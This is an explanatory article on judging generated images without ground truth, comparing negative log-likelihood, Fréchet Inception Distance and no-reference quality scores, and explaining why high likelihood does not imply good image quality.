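# Judging Generated Images Without Ground Truth: Negative Log-Likelihood, Fréchet Inception Distance and No-Reference Quality Scores Compared

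## What can be scored when there is no correct image to compare with?

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the training images as samples from an unknown probability distribution, and training as adjusting a neural network until its own distribution is close to that one. A new sample from the network should then look as if it belonged to the collection. People use image generators to illustrate text, sharpen small photographs and make artificial medical scans where privacy rules or the cost of expert labelling keep real ones scarce.

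A tester can check a classifier's answer against the right label, but an image that a network generates from random noise has no correct version to compare it with, so researchers use substitutes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a model gives to an image. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones. BRISQUE belongs to a third kind, the no-reference scores, which use only the image being scored.

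### The generators

Five families of generator matter for what follows.

- Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, each piece conditional on those before it; Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Models in Vision*, describe versions whose pieces are pixels, compressed codes or whole layers of the picture from coarse to fine.
- Normalising flows push random noise through an invertible transformation, so every image leads back to exactly one noise value.
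- Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress images into short codes and to decode random codes into new images.
- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator against a second network that learns to separate its output from real images.
- Diffusion models learn to undo the gradual addition of noise, and generate by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

Families of generative models differ in whether they can be used to compute how probable a given image is. Lai and colleagues classify autoregressive models and normalising flows as giving an exact likelihood, and VAEs and diffusion models as giving a bound or an approximation. A GAN gives no likelihood because it defines its distribution only through sampling.

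### What "no ground truth" can mean

"Ground truth" here means a paired reference, the one correct image that a given output should match. Some tasks have paired references. For example, an engineer can shrink a photograph, have a network enlarge it, and compare the result with the original using a full-reference score such as PSNR, which is based on pixel differences, or SSIM, which compares local structure.

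Even when there is an original, closeness to it is only one thing a person might want. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) distinguish between distortion, which is an image's distance from the original, and perceptual quality, which is the degree to which it looks like a natural image. In their extreme case, an algorithm that ignores its input and returns random natural photographs has perfect perceptual quality but large distortion. They also prove that, near the limit of what any algorithm can achieve, improving one worsens the other.

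An image made from noise has no original. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), writing from the US Food and Drug Administration, point out in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that such a medical image corresponds to no real individual. People still use full-reference scores on these images. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, reviewed 28 papers on medical image generation and found that a common workaround is to find the nearest real image and treat it as the original. They call such adaptations heuristic, which seems fair. *APEX* (2026) goes further. For one dataset of generated pictures, it pairs each picture with an unrelated real image in order to compute LPIPS, a learned distance between two images.

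With the paired reference gone, an evaluator may still be in quite different positions, and the phrase "no ground truth" blurs them together.

A reference set of real images may be available, even if none of them is paired with a generated image. For example, a radiology department with several thousand real brain scans can check whether its synthetic scans resemble the real ones as a group, although it cannot say what a particular synthetic scan should have looked like.

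In other cases, the evaluator has no real images and can only query a model. For example, a hospital may be allowed to share a trained network but not the patient scans it was trained on. An evaluator elsewhere can pass an image to the network and get back its probability, provided the network is of a type that computes one. GANs don't provide this probability, and neither do commercial services that return only images.

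Sometimes only the finished image is available, with no access to the generator and no agreed collection to compare it with. Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012), in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, designed BRISQUE for this situation years before the current generators existed. They were thinking of streaming video and networked phones, where the undistorted original is usually unavailable when someone wants to measure quality.

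These positions differ in the kind of information available, not just the amount. Someone testing a closed commercial generator has plenty of real photographs but no probabilities, while the hospital's colleague has probabilities but no photographs.

### What goes in at the time of use, and what went in before

Computing FID requires a set of generated images and a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, converts each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. These numbers are the image's coordinates in a feature space, where the distance between two images serves as a proxy for how much they differ in content and appearance. FID compares the mean and covariance of the generated images' coordinates with those of the real images.

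Computing NLL requires one image and one trained model, which may be the generator itself or a separate model trained for the purpose. The calculation uses no real images for comparison, but the model was trained on many. An image's probability is therefore relative to those training images and to what the model learned from them.

BRISQUE needs only the image. It measures how far the image's local contrast departs from a regular pattern found in camera photographs, and converts that departure into a score. Mittal and colleagues fitted the conversion to quality ratings from human viewers.

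A no-reference score needs no correct image when it is used, but human ratings may have gone into developing it. *DISRQAD* (2026), a benchmark for enlarged images, distinguishes NIQE, which models the statistics of natural scenes without human scores, from MUSIQ, which learns from people's ratings. Some scores can be hard to classify this way. In *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a single-image score trained on deliberately damaged photographs, without human preference labels. Each damaged photograph gets the target quality $\exp(-20p)$, where $p$ is the severity of the damage. But they chose the constant 20 by searching for the value whose predictions best followed human ratings on held-out data, so people's opinions still influenced the score through that one number.

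The label is more misleading for FID, which several works call "no-reference" although it requires real images. Deo and colleagues list it among their no-reference metrics but set aside a separate batch of real scans for it in their experiments. Jia and colleagues put it under "Non-reference Metrics" with NIQE and MUSIQ, but the formula they give a page later uses the mean and covariance of the real images. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, correctly mark FID in their table as needing a reference, but refer to a "reference-free toolkit" when they summarize the same group of methods.

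Many writers who call FID reference-free mean only that it needs no *paired* reference, but the label is still misleading. Someone who has only generated images can compute BRISQUE but not FID. Someone who also has real images must choose which ones to use for FID, and that choice affects the score. Lan and colleagues make the opposite mistake with the Inception Score, an older measure based on class predictions from the same kind of network. They mark it as needing a reference, although the formula they give uses only generated images.

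### One image or a set, fidelity or diversity

NLL and BRISQUE score each image, while FID gives one score for a whole set, and that score cannot be divided among the individual images. *M3-Score* (2026), on synthetic radiology images, notes that in practice a single FID value does not show which images are fit for further use, or whether the problem is drifting brightness, distorted geometry or inconsistent content.

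Conversely, averaging turns a single-image score into a score for a set, but the average does not measure how varied the images are. Ten thousand copies of one excellent photograph have the same average BRISQUE score as the photograph, yet a generator that produced them would be useless for most purposes. Evaluators therefore distinguish fidelity, how closely individual generated images resemble real ones, from diversity, how much of the variety of real images the generated set covers. Deo and colleagues describe two failures in these terms. In mode collapse, the generator keeps producing similar images from a few regions of the real distribution. In mode invention, it produces spurious images with features that the real data lack.

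For likelihood, a short formula shows what averaging does to diversity. Write $q$ for the distribution of the generated images and $p$ for the density that scores them. The average log-likelihood is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and the entropy $H$ grows as the generated images become more varied. Blau and Michaeli, who mention log-likelihood as a possible no-reference measure, print the entropy with a plus sign, and take a small divergence as a sign of both high average quality and large diversity. Expanding the definition of the divergence gives a minus. Of two sets at the same divergence from $p$, the more varied one gets the *worse* average.

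Scores computed over a set of images can reflect a loss of variety, but a single number such as FID combines it with loss of fidelity. Precision and recall measure the two separately. Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real ones, and recall measures variety as the share of that region that the generated images cover.

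Some papers use "fidelity" in a different sense from the one above. Mittal and colleagues use it to mean closeness to a paired reference, and Lan and colleagues sometimes use it to mean agreement with a text prompt.

### A smeared finger and a sixth finger

Image generators are known for drawing hands badly. A finger may be smeared or merge with the one next to it. A hand may also have six fingers but otherwise look right, with sharp detail, even lighting, natural skin and good proportions.

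The smeared finger is an artefact, a visible rendering defect like blur, noise or blocking. The sharp sixth finger is a hallucination, content that is rendered plausibly but is false to the training data, the measured object or the world. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. They treat a wrong number of fingers as a hallucination only if the image is clear enough to count them, and they put severely deformed fingers in a separate class.

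Whether generated content is false depends on what it is compared with. An extra finger is false to a training set in which every hand had five, even though some people are born with six. In medical imaging, the standard is often one particular patient. Granstedt and colleagues show a CT scan that a network had enlarged from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The network added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots, which are evident only beside the full-resolution scan. They also show a scan with line artefacts caused by the machine's limited tilt, which anyone can see without a reference scan.

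Wholly synthetic images, which depict no real patient, can be judged against the anatomical knowledge in the entire training set. By that standard, an extra optic disc (the spot where the nerve leaves the eye) in a retinal image is a hallucination, and a checkerboard pattern across a tissue image is an artefact. An ordinary-looking lesion in a synthetic chest scan would seem to be no error if such lesions are about as common in the synthetic scans as in the training set, whereas the same lesion added to a real patient's scan could lead to treatment.

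*On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) finds no agreed definition of hallucination and recommends a narrow one, limited to realistic-looking content that is false when compared with reference scans. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) treats hallucination as a new form of artefact, unlike the older forms that clinicians can often recognise as imaging errors. Granstedt and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible errors but concede that plausibility varies in degree and depends on the observer, so an error obvious to a radiologist may convince a patient.

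The distinction is worth keeping even though its boundary is imprecise, because the two faults require different evidence. A smear is visible in the pixels, while recognizing a sixth finger as a fault also requires knowing that hands in the collection have five.

The table lists what an evaluator must have for each of the three main scores, and what comes back.

| Score | Needed at the time of use | Built in earlier | Returned |
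|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | One image; a model that can give it a probability or density, or a bound on one | The model's training images | One number per image, often in bits per dimension (NLL in bits divided by the number of colour values); lower means more probable |
| FID | A set of generated images; a reference set; Inception-v3 | The photographs from which Inception-v3 learned to recognise objects | One number for the whole generated set; lower means closer to the reference set |
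| BRISQUE | One image | Contrast statistics of natural photographs; human quality ratings | One number per image; lower means better |

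## How is the negative log-likelihood of an image computed, and under which model?

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 whole numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A probability model gives every possible list a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. The likelihood of an image $x$ is the probability $P(x)$ that the model gives it. Likelihoods of images are tiny, so researchers work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), $-\log P(x)$.

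With logarithms to base 2, the NLL is also a file size. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, point out that the average NLL equals the average number of bits that a lossless compressor built on the model would need per image. Dividing by the number of colour values $D$ gives bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log_2 P(x)}{D} = \frac{\text{NLL in nats}}{D \ln 2},$$

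where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. At 3.0 bits per dimension, a 32 by 32 colour image has an NLL of 3.0 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits, or about 6,388 nats. The raw file takes 8 bits per value, 24,576 bits in all. Small differences on this scale correspond to large differences in probability: 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits, so the better model gives the image nearly two billion times the probability.

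The divisor is easy to get wrong. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives a formula that divides by the number of pixels, which would turn a score of 3.0 into 9.0. But the results it lists, such as 3.08 for the older flow model Flow++ on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of 32 by 32 photographs), are divided by the number of colour values.

### From a model to a number

An autoregressive model gives the NLL most directly, through the chain rule of probability:

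$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

For each colour value, the network outputs 256 probabilities, one per possible value. The evaluator looks up the probability of the value that occurs in the image and sums the negative logarithms. A network that gave every true value a probability of 1/8 would score 3 bits per dimension. The result is exact, and it is fast to compute when the network can process all the positions of a finished image in parallel. Generation is slower because each value depends on the ones generated before it.

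A normalising flow uses the change-of-variables formula. Its invertible function $f$ carries the image to a noise value, and with standard Gaussian noise the NLL is

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The squared norm is small when the image lands near the centre of the noise distribution. The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around the image. Without it, a network could score well by squeezing every image into the centre. Computing a determinant for thousands of dimensions is normally slow. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a model called TarFlow, which changes each patch of the image using only the patches before it. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant depends only on its diagonal.

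For a VAE, the probability of an image is a sum over every code $z$ that could have produced it, and nobody can compute that sum. The encoder $e(z \mid x)$, which proposes likely codes for an image, gives a bound instead, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{e(z\mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(e(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image, and the second penalizes codes that are unusual under the model's own code distribution $p(z)$. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so its negative is an upper bound on the true NLL. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), which studies text models, follows the usual practice of reporting this upper bound when the exact value is intractable. A VAE with a reported bound of 3.5 might therefore have a lower true NLL than an autoregressive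 model with an exact NLL of 3.4.

Diffusion models offer two main routes. One adds up ELBO terms over all the noise levels, which takes hundreds to thousands of network evaluations, according to Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*. The other replaces the random noising process with a deterministic one, the probability-flow differential equation $dx_t/dt = v_t(x_t)$, which moves an image smoothly to a noise value $x_T$. The log-density then follows from

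$$\log p(x) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v_t(x_t)\,dt,$$

where the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_t$ is the rate at which the motion spreads neighbouring images apart. It plays the part that the determinant plays in a normalising flow.

This value is exact only in principle. Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026) explain in *StAD* that the computation needed for an exact divergence grows with the square of the number of dimensions, so evaluators usually estimate the divergence with random vectors. Even with that shortcut, their diffusion model needed about 980 network evaluations on CIFAR-10. Using too few steps gives meaningless values. Ai and colleagues evaluated a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion that learns $v_t$ directly, and got 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps but −9.93 with 8. A negative value is impossible for an 8-bit image because it would mean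 a probability above one.

Both groups train an extra network output to predict the divergence with less computation. One version by Ai and colleagues reproduces the 3.12 in 8 steps, while another gives 1.34 in 4 steps. The lower number is not an improvement, because both estimate the result of the slow calculation and should be as close to it as possible. Jagwani and colleagues cut the evaluations to 250, and the CIFAR-10 average rose only from 3.40 to 3.43, but the standard deviation between images fell from 0.58 to 0.44. Doubling the random vectors in the slow method had hardly changed that spread, which suggests that the spread mostly reflected real differences between images and that the fast method understates some of them. This matters little for comparing models but more for scoring single images.

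Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, derive the average NLL of a dataset by treating diffusion as a chain rule across noise levels instead of pixels. For Gaussian noise, they show that this average is half the squared denoising error, integrated over all signal-to-noise ratios. The identity assumes that the network's predictions for separate pixels fit one joint distribution. Their training does not enforce this, so they call the measured value a surrogate. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses a cruder substitute, the average denoising error under the usual reweighted training objective. This error can rank class labels for one image but does not convert into bits.

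GANs give no likelihood, so an evaluator would have to estimate the density from the images they produce. Ermon notes in the Stanford lecture slides *Evaluating Generative Models* that a density cannot, in general, be estimated from samples without bias. A once-common workaround, the Parzen window, places a small Gaussian on each generated image and computes the log-likelihood of real test images under the resulting mixture. Theis and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, where a higher score was supposed to mean a better model. A simple clustering method scored 313 nats, while samples from the true distribution scored only 243.

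### Why two values may not be comparable

Flows and continuous diffusion models compute a density, whereas stored images are whole numbers. A density can grow without limit by forming ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers, even for test images. The standard remedy is dequantisation, which adds uniform random noise $u$ between 0 and 1 to every colour value. Theis and colleagues show why this works:

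$$\mathbb{E}_u[\log p(x+u)] \;\le\; \log \int_{[0,1]^D} p(x+u)\,du = \log P(x).$$

The right-hand side is a proper log-probability for the stored 8-bit image, but the usual benchmark estimates the left-hand side. So even for a flow, whose density is exact, the reported NLL is usually an upper bound on the NLL of the stored image.

Densities also depend on units. Many programs rescale colour values to run from −1 to 1, which makes each step 1/128 wide and the density 128 times higher per dimension. Jagwani and colleagues add 7 bits per dimension to undo this. Without that correction, their result of 3.40 bits per dimension would be −3.60.

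A reported likelihood and the generated images can come from different models, because the noise used for each can differ. Zhai and colleagues use narrow uniform noise when they measure likelihood, but found that attractive samples need Gaussian noise more than ten times as wide, followed by a denoising step. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) uses Zhai and colleagues' wider noise level in its experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) train a successor to TarFlow entirely on likelihood and then denoise its output repeatedly, so the finished images are not direct samples from the density that the network learned.

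Latent-space models raise a harder problem because their likelihood is that of a compressed code, not of the image. An autoencoder first compresses the image, say from 196,608 colour values to a code of 4,096 numbers, and the model learns the distribution of the codes. Doubling every number in the code, and halving it again before decoding, would leave the pictures unchanged but add one bit per code dimension to the NLL. If the code consists of discrete tokens, the token probabilities can be exact, but they leave out the fine detail that the autoencoder discarded, which a pixel model's NLL includes.

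Results reported under the same dataset name can come from different versions of the images, so they may not be comparable. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) lists one earlier method at 3.69 bits per dimension on the original release of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels and 3.44 on a release with smoother resizing, a difference of 768 bits per image.

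### Current results

The table gives recent values in bits per dimension, all for real images.

| Source | Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 32 | ImageNet 64 | ImageNet 128 | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Flow | – | – | below 3 | – | Exact density, dequantised |
| Shen and colleagues | Diffusion | 2.50 | 3.01 | 2.91 | 2.59 | Upper bound |
| Ai and colleagues | Flow matching, 1,024 steps | 3.12 | – | 3.34 | – | Numerical estimate |
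| Jagwani and colleagues | Diffusion, slow method | 3.40 | 3.78 | – | – | Numerical estimate |
| Aharoni and Pfister | Diffusion, Gaussian noise | 3.24 | – | – | – | Surrogate from denoising error |

Shen and colleagues have the lowest numbers in the table, although they list a rival at 2.35 on CIFAR-10. Much of their advantage comes from the bound rather than a better network. With the ordinary ELBO they report 2.69 on CIFAR-10 and 3.53 on ImageNet 32, slightly worse than older diffusion models that had trained for far longer. Their new bound, which omits a term that vanishes as the starting noise shrinks, lowers these to 2.50 and 3.01. They also built a working lossless compressor that used 2.57 bits per dimension, which gives some independent support for the lower CIFAR-10 figure.

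### Whose images, and whose probabilities

These benchmark results score *held-out real images* with the generator under test. Write $r$ for the distribution of real images and $q$ for the generator's. The average NLL is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}[-\log q(x)] = H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(r)$ is the same for every generator, so differences between generators come from the divergence, which becomes very large if $q$ gives almost no probability to some kind of real image. For example, a face generator that never learned to draw people with glasses would have a very high negative log-likelihood on every real face with glasses. The score therefore measures how well a generator covers the real data. It is a poor measure of how the output looks, because the calculation uses no generated images, and a generator that mostly produces rubbish can still do well. Nobody knows $H(r)$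 for photographs, so a score of 2.5 does not show how much the generator could still improve.

Scoring *generated images with the generator that made them* gives a very different average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log q(x)] = H(q).$$

The expected NLL of a generator's images under that same generator is the entropy of its output. The calculation uses no real images, and a generator that always produces the same image gets the best possible score. For individual images, the NLL can help identify outputs that are unusual for that generator, but a generator that has learned to draw six-fingered hands may assign them a typical NLL.

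A generator's own likelihood can still help improve its images. Ai and colleagues use one optimisation step to adjust the starting noise and raise the predicted likelihood of the resulting image. With this adjustment, a generator using two sampling steps reached a better FID on CIFAR-10 than a flow-matching model using 1,024. They measured the benefit over a whole set of images, so the experiment does not show that the likelihood can be used to identify individual bad images.

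Someone with images from a GAN or a closed commercial service can use *a separate density model trained on real images*. If $p$ is that model's distribution, the average NLL is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q)$, the quantity from the previous section that penalizes a generator for variety as well as for departing from $p$. The separate model need not share the generator's mistakes, so it is the more promising way to judge a single generated image. But it has mistakes of its own, and a plain, smooth picture can get a low NLL as easily as a realistic one. The NLL also cannot show what the generator has left out, because it is computed only on images the generator produced.

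If a paper reports "NLL" without naming both the images and the model, readers cannot tell whether the score tests coverage or measures entropy.

### Densities fitted to features

An evaluator can also fit the density to features instead of pixels. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, do this for any generator that can produce samples, GANs included. They pass the images through DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and place a Gaussian on the features $\varphi(x_j)$ of each of $m$ generated images:

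$$p(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{N}\big(\varphi(x);\, \varphi(x_j),\, \sigma_j^2 I\big).$$

They choose the widths $\sigma_j$ to make the *training* images as probable as possible, then score held-out real images:

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\log p(\text{test images}) - C,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant that would give an ideal generator a score of zero. Lower is better.

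The construction resembles a Parzen window, but giving each Gaussian its own width lets the score penalize copying. If a generated image nearly duplicates a training image, the best width for its Gaussian is almost zero, and a Gaussian that narrow adds almost nothing to the likelihood of the test images. In the experiments of Jiralerspong and colleagues, the score worsened when they blurred images, removed classes or substituted copies of the training data, and it was more sensitive to lost fidelity than to lost diversity. It mostly ranked generators in the same order as FID. Because the score uses a density over DINOv2 features, it can't be converted to bits per dimension, and it reflects only the differences between images that those features capture.

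To score a single generated image, Jiralerspong and colleagues reverse the roles. They centre the Gaussians on real test images, fit the widths to the training set, and compute the density at the generated image's features. They ranked the CIFAR-10 output of recent generators this way and looked at examples. The top half generally looked good, and the bottom half contained many obvious fakes. They describe the ranking as imperfect but possibly good enough to filter out poor images.

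## Does a high likelihood mean a good image?

Jiralerspong and colleagues had some success sorting generated images by their density in a feature space. The ordinary likelihood, computed on pixels, is a much less reliable guide to quality. A generator can have an excellent likelihood and still produce almost nothing but rubbish, and the individual images with the highest likelihood are often blank or blurred.

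### A good likelihood from a generator of noise

Theis and colleagues give a short argument, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, that likelihood and visual quality can come apart. Start with a model $p$ that gives real photographs a high likelihood and also generates good images. Then build a new generator that draws from $p$ only 1% of the time and otherwise emits random noise, with distribution $n$:

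$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,n(x).$$

Ninety-nine of every hundred generated images are now noise. But $n(x)$ cannot be negative, so $m(x)$ is at least $0.01\,p(x)$, and

$$-\ln m(x) \;\le\; -\ln p(x) + \ln 100.$$

Each photograph's NLL rises by at most $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats, which is 0.002 bits per dimension over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Benchmark tables usually give two decimal places, so the ruined generator would often get the same published score as the original. Even with one good image in a million, the NLL would rise by at most 13.8 nats, or 0.006 bits per dimension.

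The loss is so small because it stays fixed, while the NLL of an image grows with the number of colour values. A held-out photograph may have a probability of around $2^{-9000}$, and dividing that by 100 barely changes its logarithm.

A model that generates terrible images can still rank other images well by likelihood. Suppose that $n$ is uniform over all 8-bit images. Each noise image then has an NLL of almost exactly 8 bits per dimension under $m$, while a photograph might have 3. The mixture ranks noise far below photographs even though almost everything it generates is noise. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about classification, where the label the mixture gives a photograph depends almost entirely on $p$.

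Their converse case is a generator that stores its training photographs and returns one at random, with Gaussian noise too faint to see. The output looks perfect, but a new photograph lies far from every stored one, so the model assigns it a very low density. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and the nearest stored photograph differs from the new one by 30 grey levels per colour value. The squared distance contributes $30^2/2 = 450$ nats per value, which makes the NLL about 650 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for the uncompressed file.

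Theis and colleagues also combine the two cases by replacing the noise in the mixture with the memorising generator. Then 99% of the output looks real, and the log-likelihood again changes by at most 4.6 nats. Mixing in such a generator can therefore make almost any model produce realistic samples without noticeably changing its benchmark score.

Nobody would train such models on purpose, so the argument doesn't show how often likelihood and quality diverge in practice. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models with better likelihoods fooled human observers more often. But that experiment used small image patches, and all the models had the same kind of training objective.

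### The most probable image is not a typical one

Judging single images, rather than generators, raises a different difficulty, which a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence with 600 heads is less probable by a factor of $2^{234}$, but there are so many such sequences that nearly every real run of tosses has about 600 heads.

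These ordinary outcomes make up the typical set, which information theorists define as the outcomes whose NLL is close to the entropy of the distribution. In high dimensions, almost every sample falls in this set, but the most probable outcome can lie well outside it.

A standard Gaussian in $D = 3{,}072$ dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has the log-density

$$\ln p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 - \tfrac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

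At the centre, the first term is zero. A random sample has a squared length of about 3,072, give or take 78, so its log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than the centre's, or 0.72 bits per dimension. That is a large gap by the standards of image benchmarks. The samples lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre, and in practice none falls near the centre itself.

If the Gaussian describes random grain around an average picture, its centre, where likelihood is highest, is that picture without grain. Smoothing a photograph moves it towards the centre. A blurred image can therefore have a higher likelihood than a sharp one even under a perfect model, so better training would not necessarily remove the problem.

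### Why the average favours repetitive generators

The same effect distorts comparisons between generators when an evaluator scores their images with a separate density model $p$. If $q$ is the distribution of a generator's images, their average log-likelihood is again $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - H(q)$, so for a given KL divergence, a generator whose images have higher entropy scores lower.

The Gaussian shows how strongly average log-likelihood can favour low variety. Let $p$ be the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and compare a generator that samples from it exactly with one that has the right mean but half the standard deviation. The second generator's divergence from $p$ is 977 nats, against zero for the first. But its entropy is 2,129 nats lower, so its samples' average log-likelihood under $p$ is higher by 1,152 nats, or 0.54 bits per dimension. An evaluator using this average would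 choose the generator that had lost much of the variety.

### House numbers more probable than animals

A generative model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images, which are unlike its training data, than to images similar to that data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Glow, a normalising flow, although many researchers had expected likelihood to be good at recognising out-of-distribution images. Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, and tested on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the house numbers had the higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59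 bits per dimension.

A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. An autoregressive model and a VAE behaved the same way, and neither stopping training early nor averaging five flows helped. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not show the reverse effect of giving CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

For a simplified flow, one that stretches space equally around every image, Nalisnick and colleagues offer an explanation. They expand the log-density around the average image $x_0$, which is nearly the same for both datasets. With $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ for the covariances of the unfamiliar and the training images,

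$$\mathbb{E}_a[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_b[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_a - \Sigma_b)\big\}.$$

The log-density curves downwards around $x_0$, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher average. The colour values of the house numbers have 11 to 21% less variance than those of CIFAR-10, depending on the channel. In effect, the house numbers sit nearer the centre, like the Gaussian outcomes that are more probable than any typical sample. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but they used it to predict correctly that moving all the colours towards grey would raise the likelihood of both datasets.

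In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue that images with high likelihoods have simplicity in common. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks and scored the results with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose at every step as the noise turned into a flat colour. They then compressed images from a dozen datasets with ordinary lossless software. For two models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. File size alone separated images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 about as badly as the likelihood did.

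Diffusion models show the same bias. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the models' most probable images. Their method stops the usual generation process at a chosen noise level and finishes with a deterministic equation that moves the image toward regions of high density. On CIFAR-10, every image they made this way had a higher likelihood than all of the 512 ordinary samples they compared it with, but the images were unrealistic. Starting from high noise gave blank images, moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings even though the training data contained no cartoons, and low noise gave blurry photographs.

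Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. The correlation between likelihood and PNG file size had a magnitude of 97%, but the 1,344 images used to calculate it include heavily blurred versions of the same faces. This probably makes the relation look tighter than it is among ordinary photographs. Karczewski and colleagues note that earlier work attributed the success of some samplers to avoiding images with very low likelihood. Their results imply that a good sampler must also avoid images with very high likelihood.

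### A ranking that depends on the units

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection: even with a perfect density model, the ranking of images by density depends on how the images are described in numbers. If an invertible function $f$ turns the description $x$ into $f(x)$, the density is divided by $\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|$. Rescaling all colour values shifts every image's log-density by the same amount, but for other functions the determinant can differ from one image to another, which can reverse their order. A suitable $f$ even gives every image the same density.

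A familiar case is the brightness scale of image files, where the physical amount of light is roughly the stored value raised to the power 2.2. Take two nearly uniform pictures, one with stored values around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other around 0.8. Converting both to amounts of light leaves the pictures unchanged but raises the log-density of the dark one by 3.6 bits per dimension relative to the bright one, more than three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

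This objection only partly applies to models that give probabilities to whole 8-bit images, because renaming the items in a finite list does not change their probabilities. The choice of scale still matters when a camera or program rounds brightness to 256 levels. But the autoregressive model that Nalisnick and colleagues tested gives such probabilities, and it also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers, so the choice of units cannot explain the whole paradox.

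### Do the corrections work?

One remedy is to divide the likelihood by that of a second, less specialised model $p_0$. Any change of description multiplies both densities by the same determinant, which cancels, so the ratio $p(x)/p_0(x)$ does not depend on the units. Ren and colleagues train the second model on randomly altered copies of the training images so that it captures mostly background statistics. In Serrà and colleagues' comparison, this ratio separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.912. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one; guessing gives 0.5.

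Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with compression software. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size of an image in bits per dimension, their score is

$$S(x) = \text{NLL}(x) - L(x),$$

with the NLL also in bits per dimension. A flat image has a low NLL, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so the subtraction removes its advantage. The score is a likelihood ratio in which $p_0$ is the distribution implied by the compressor.

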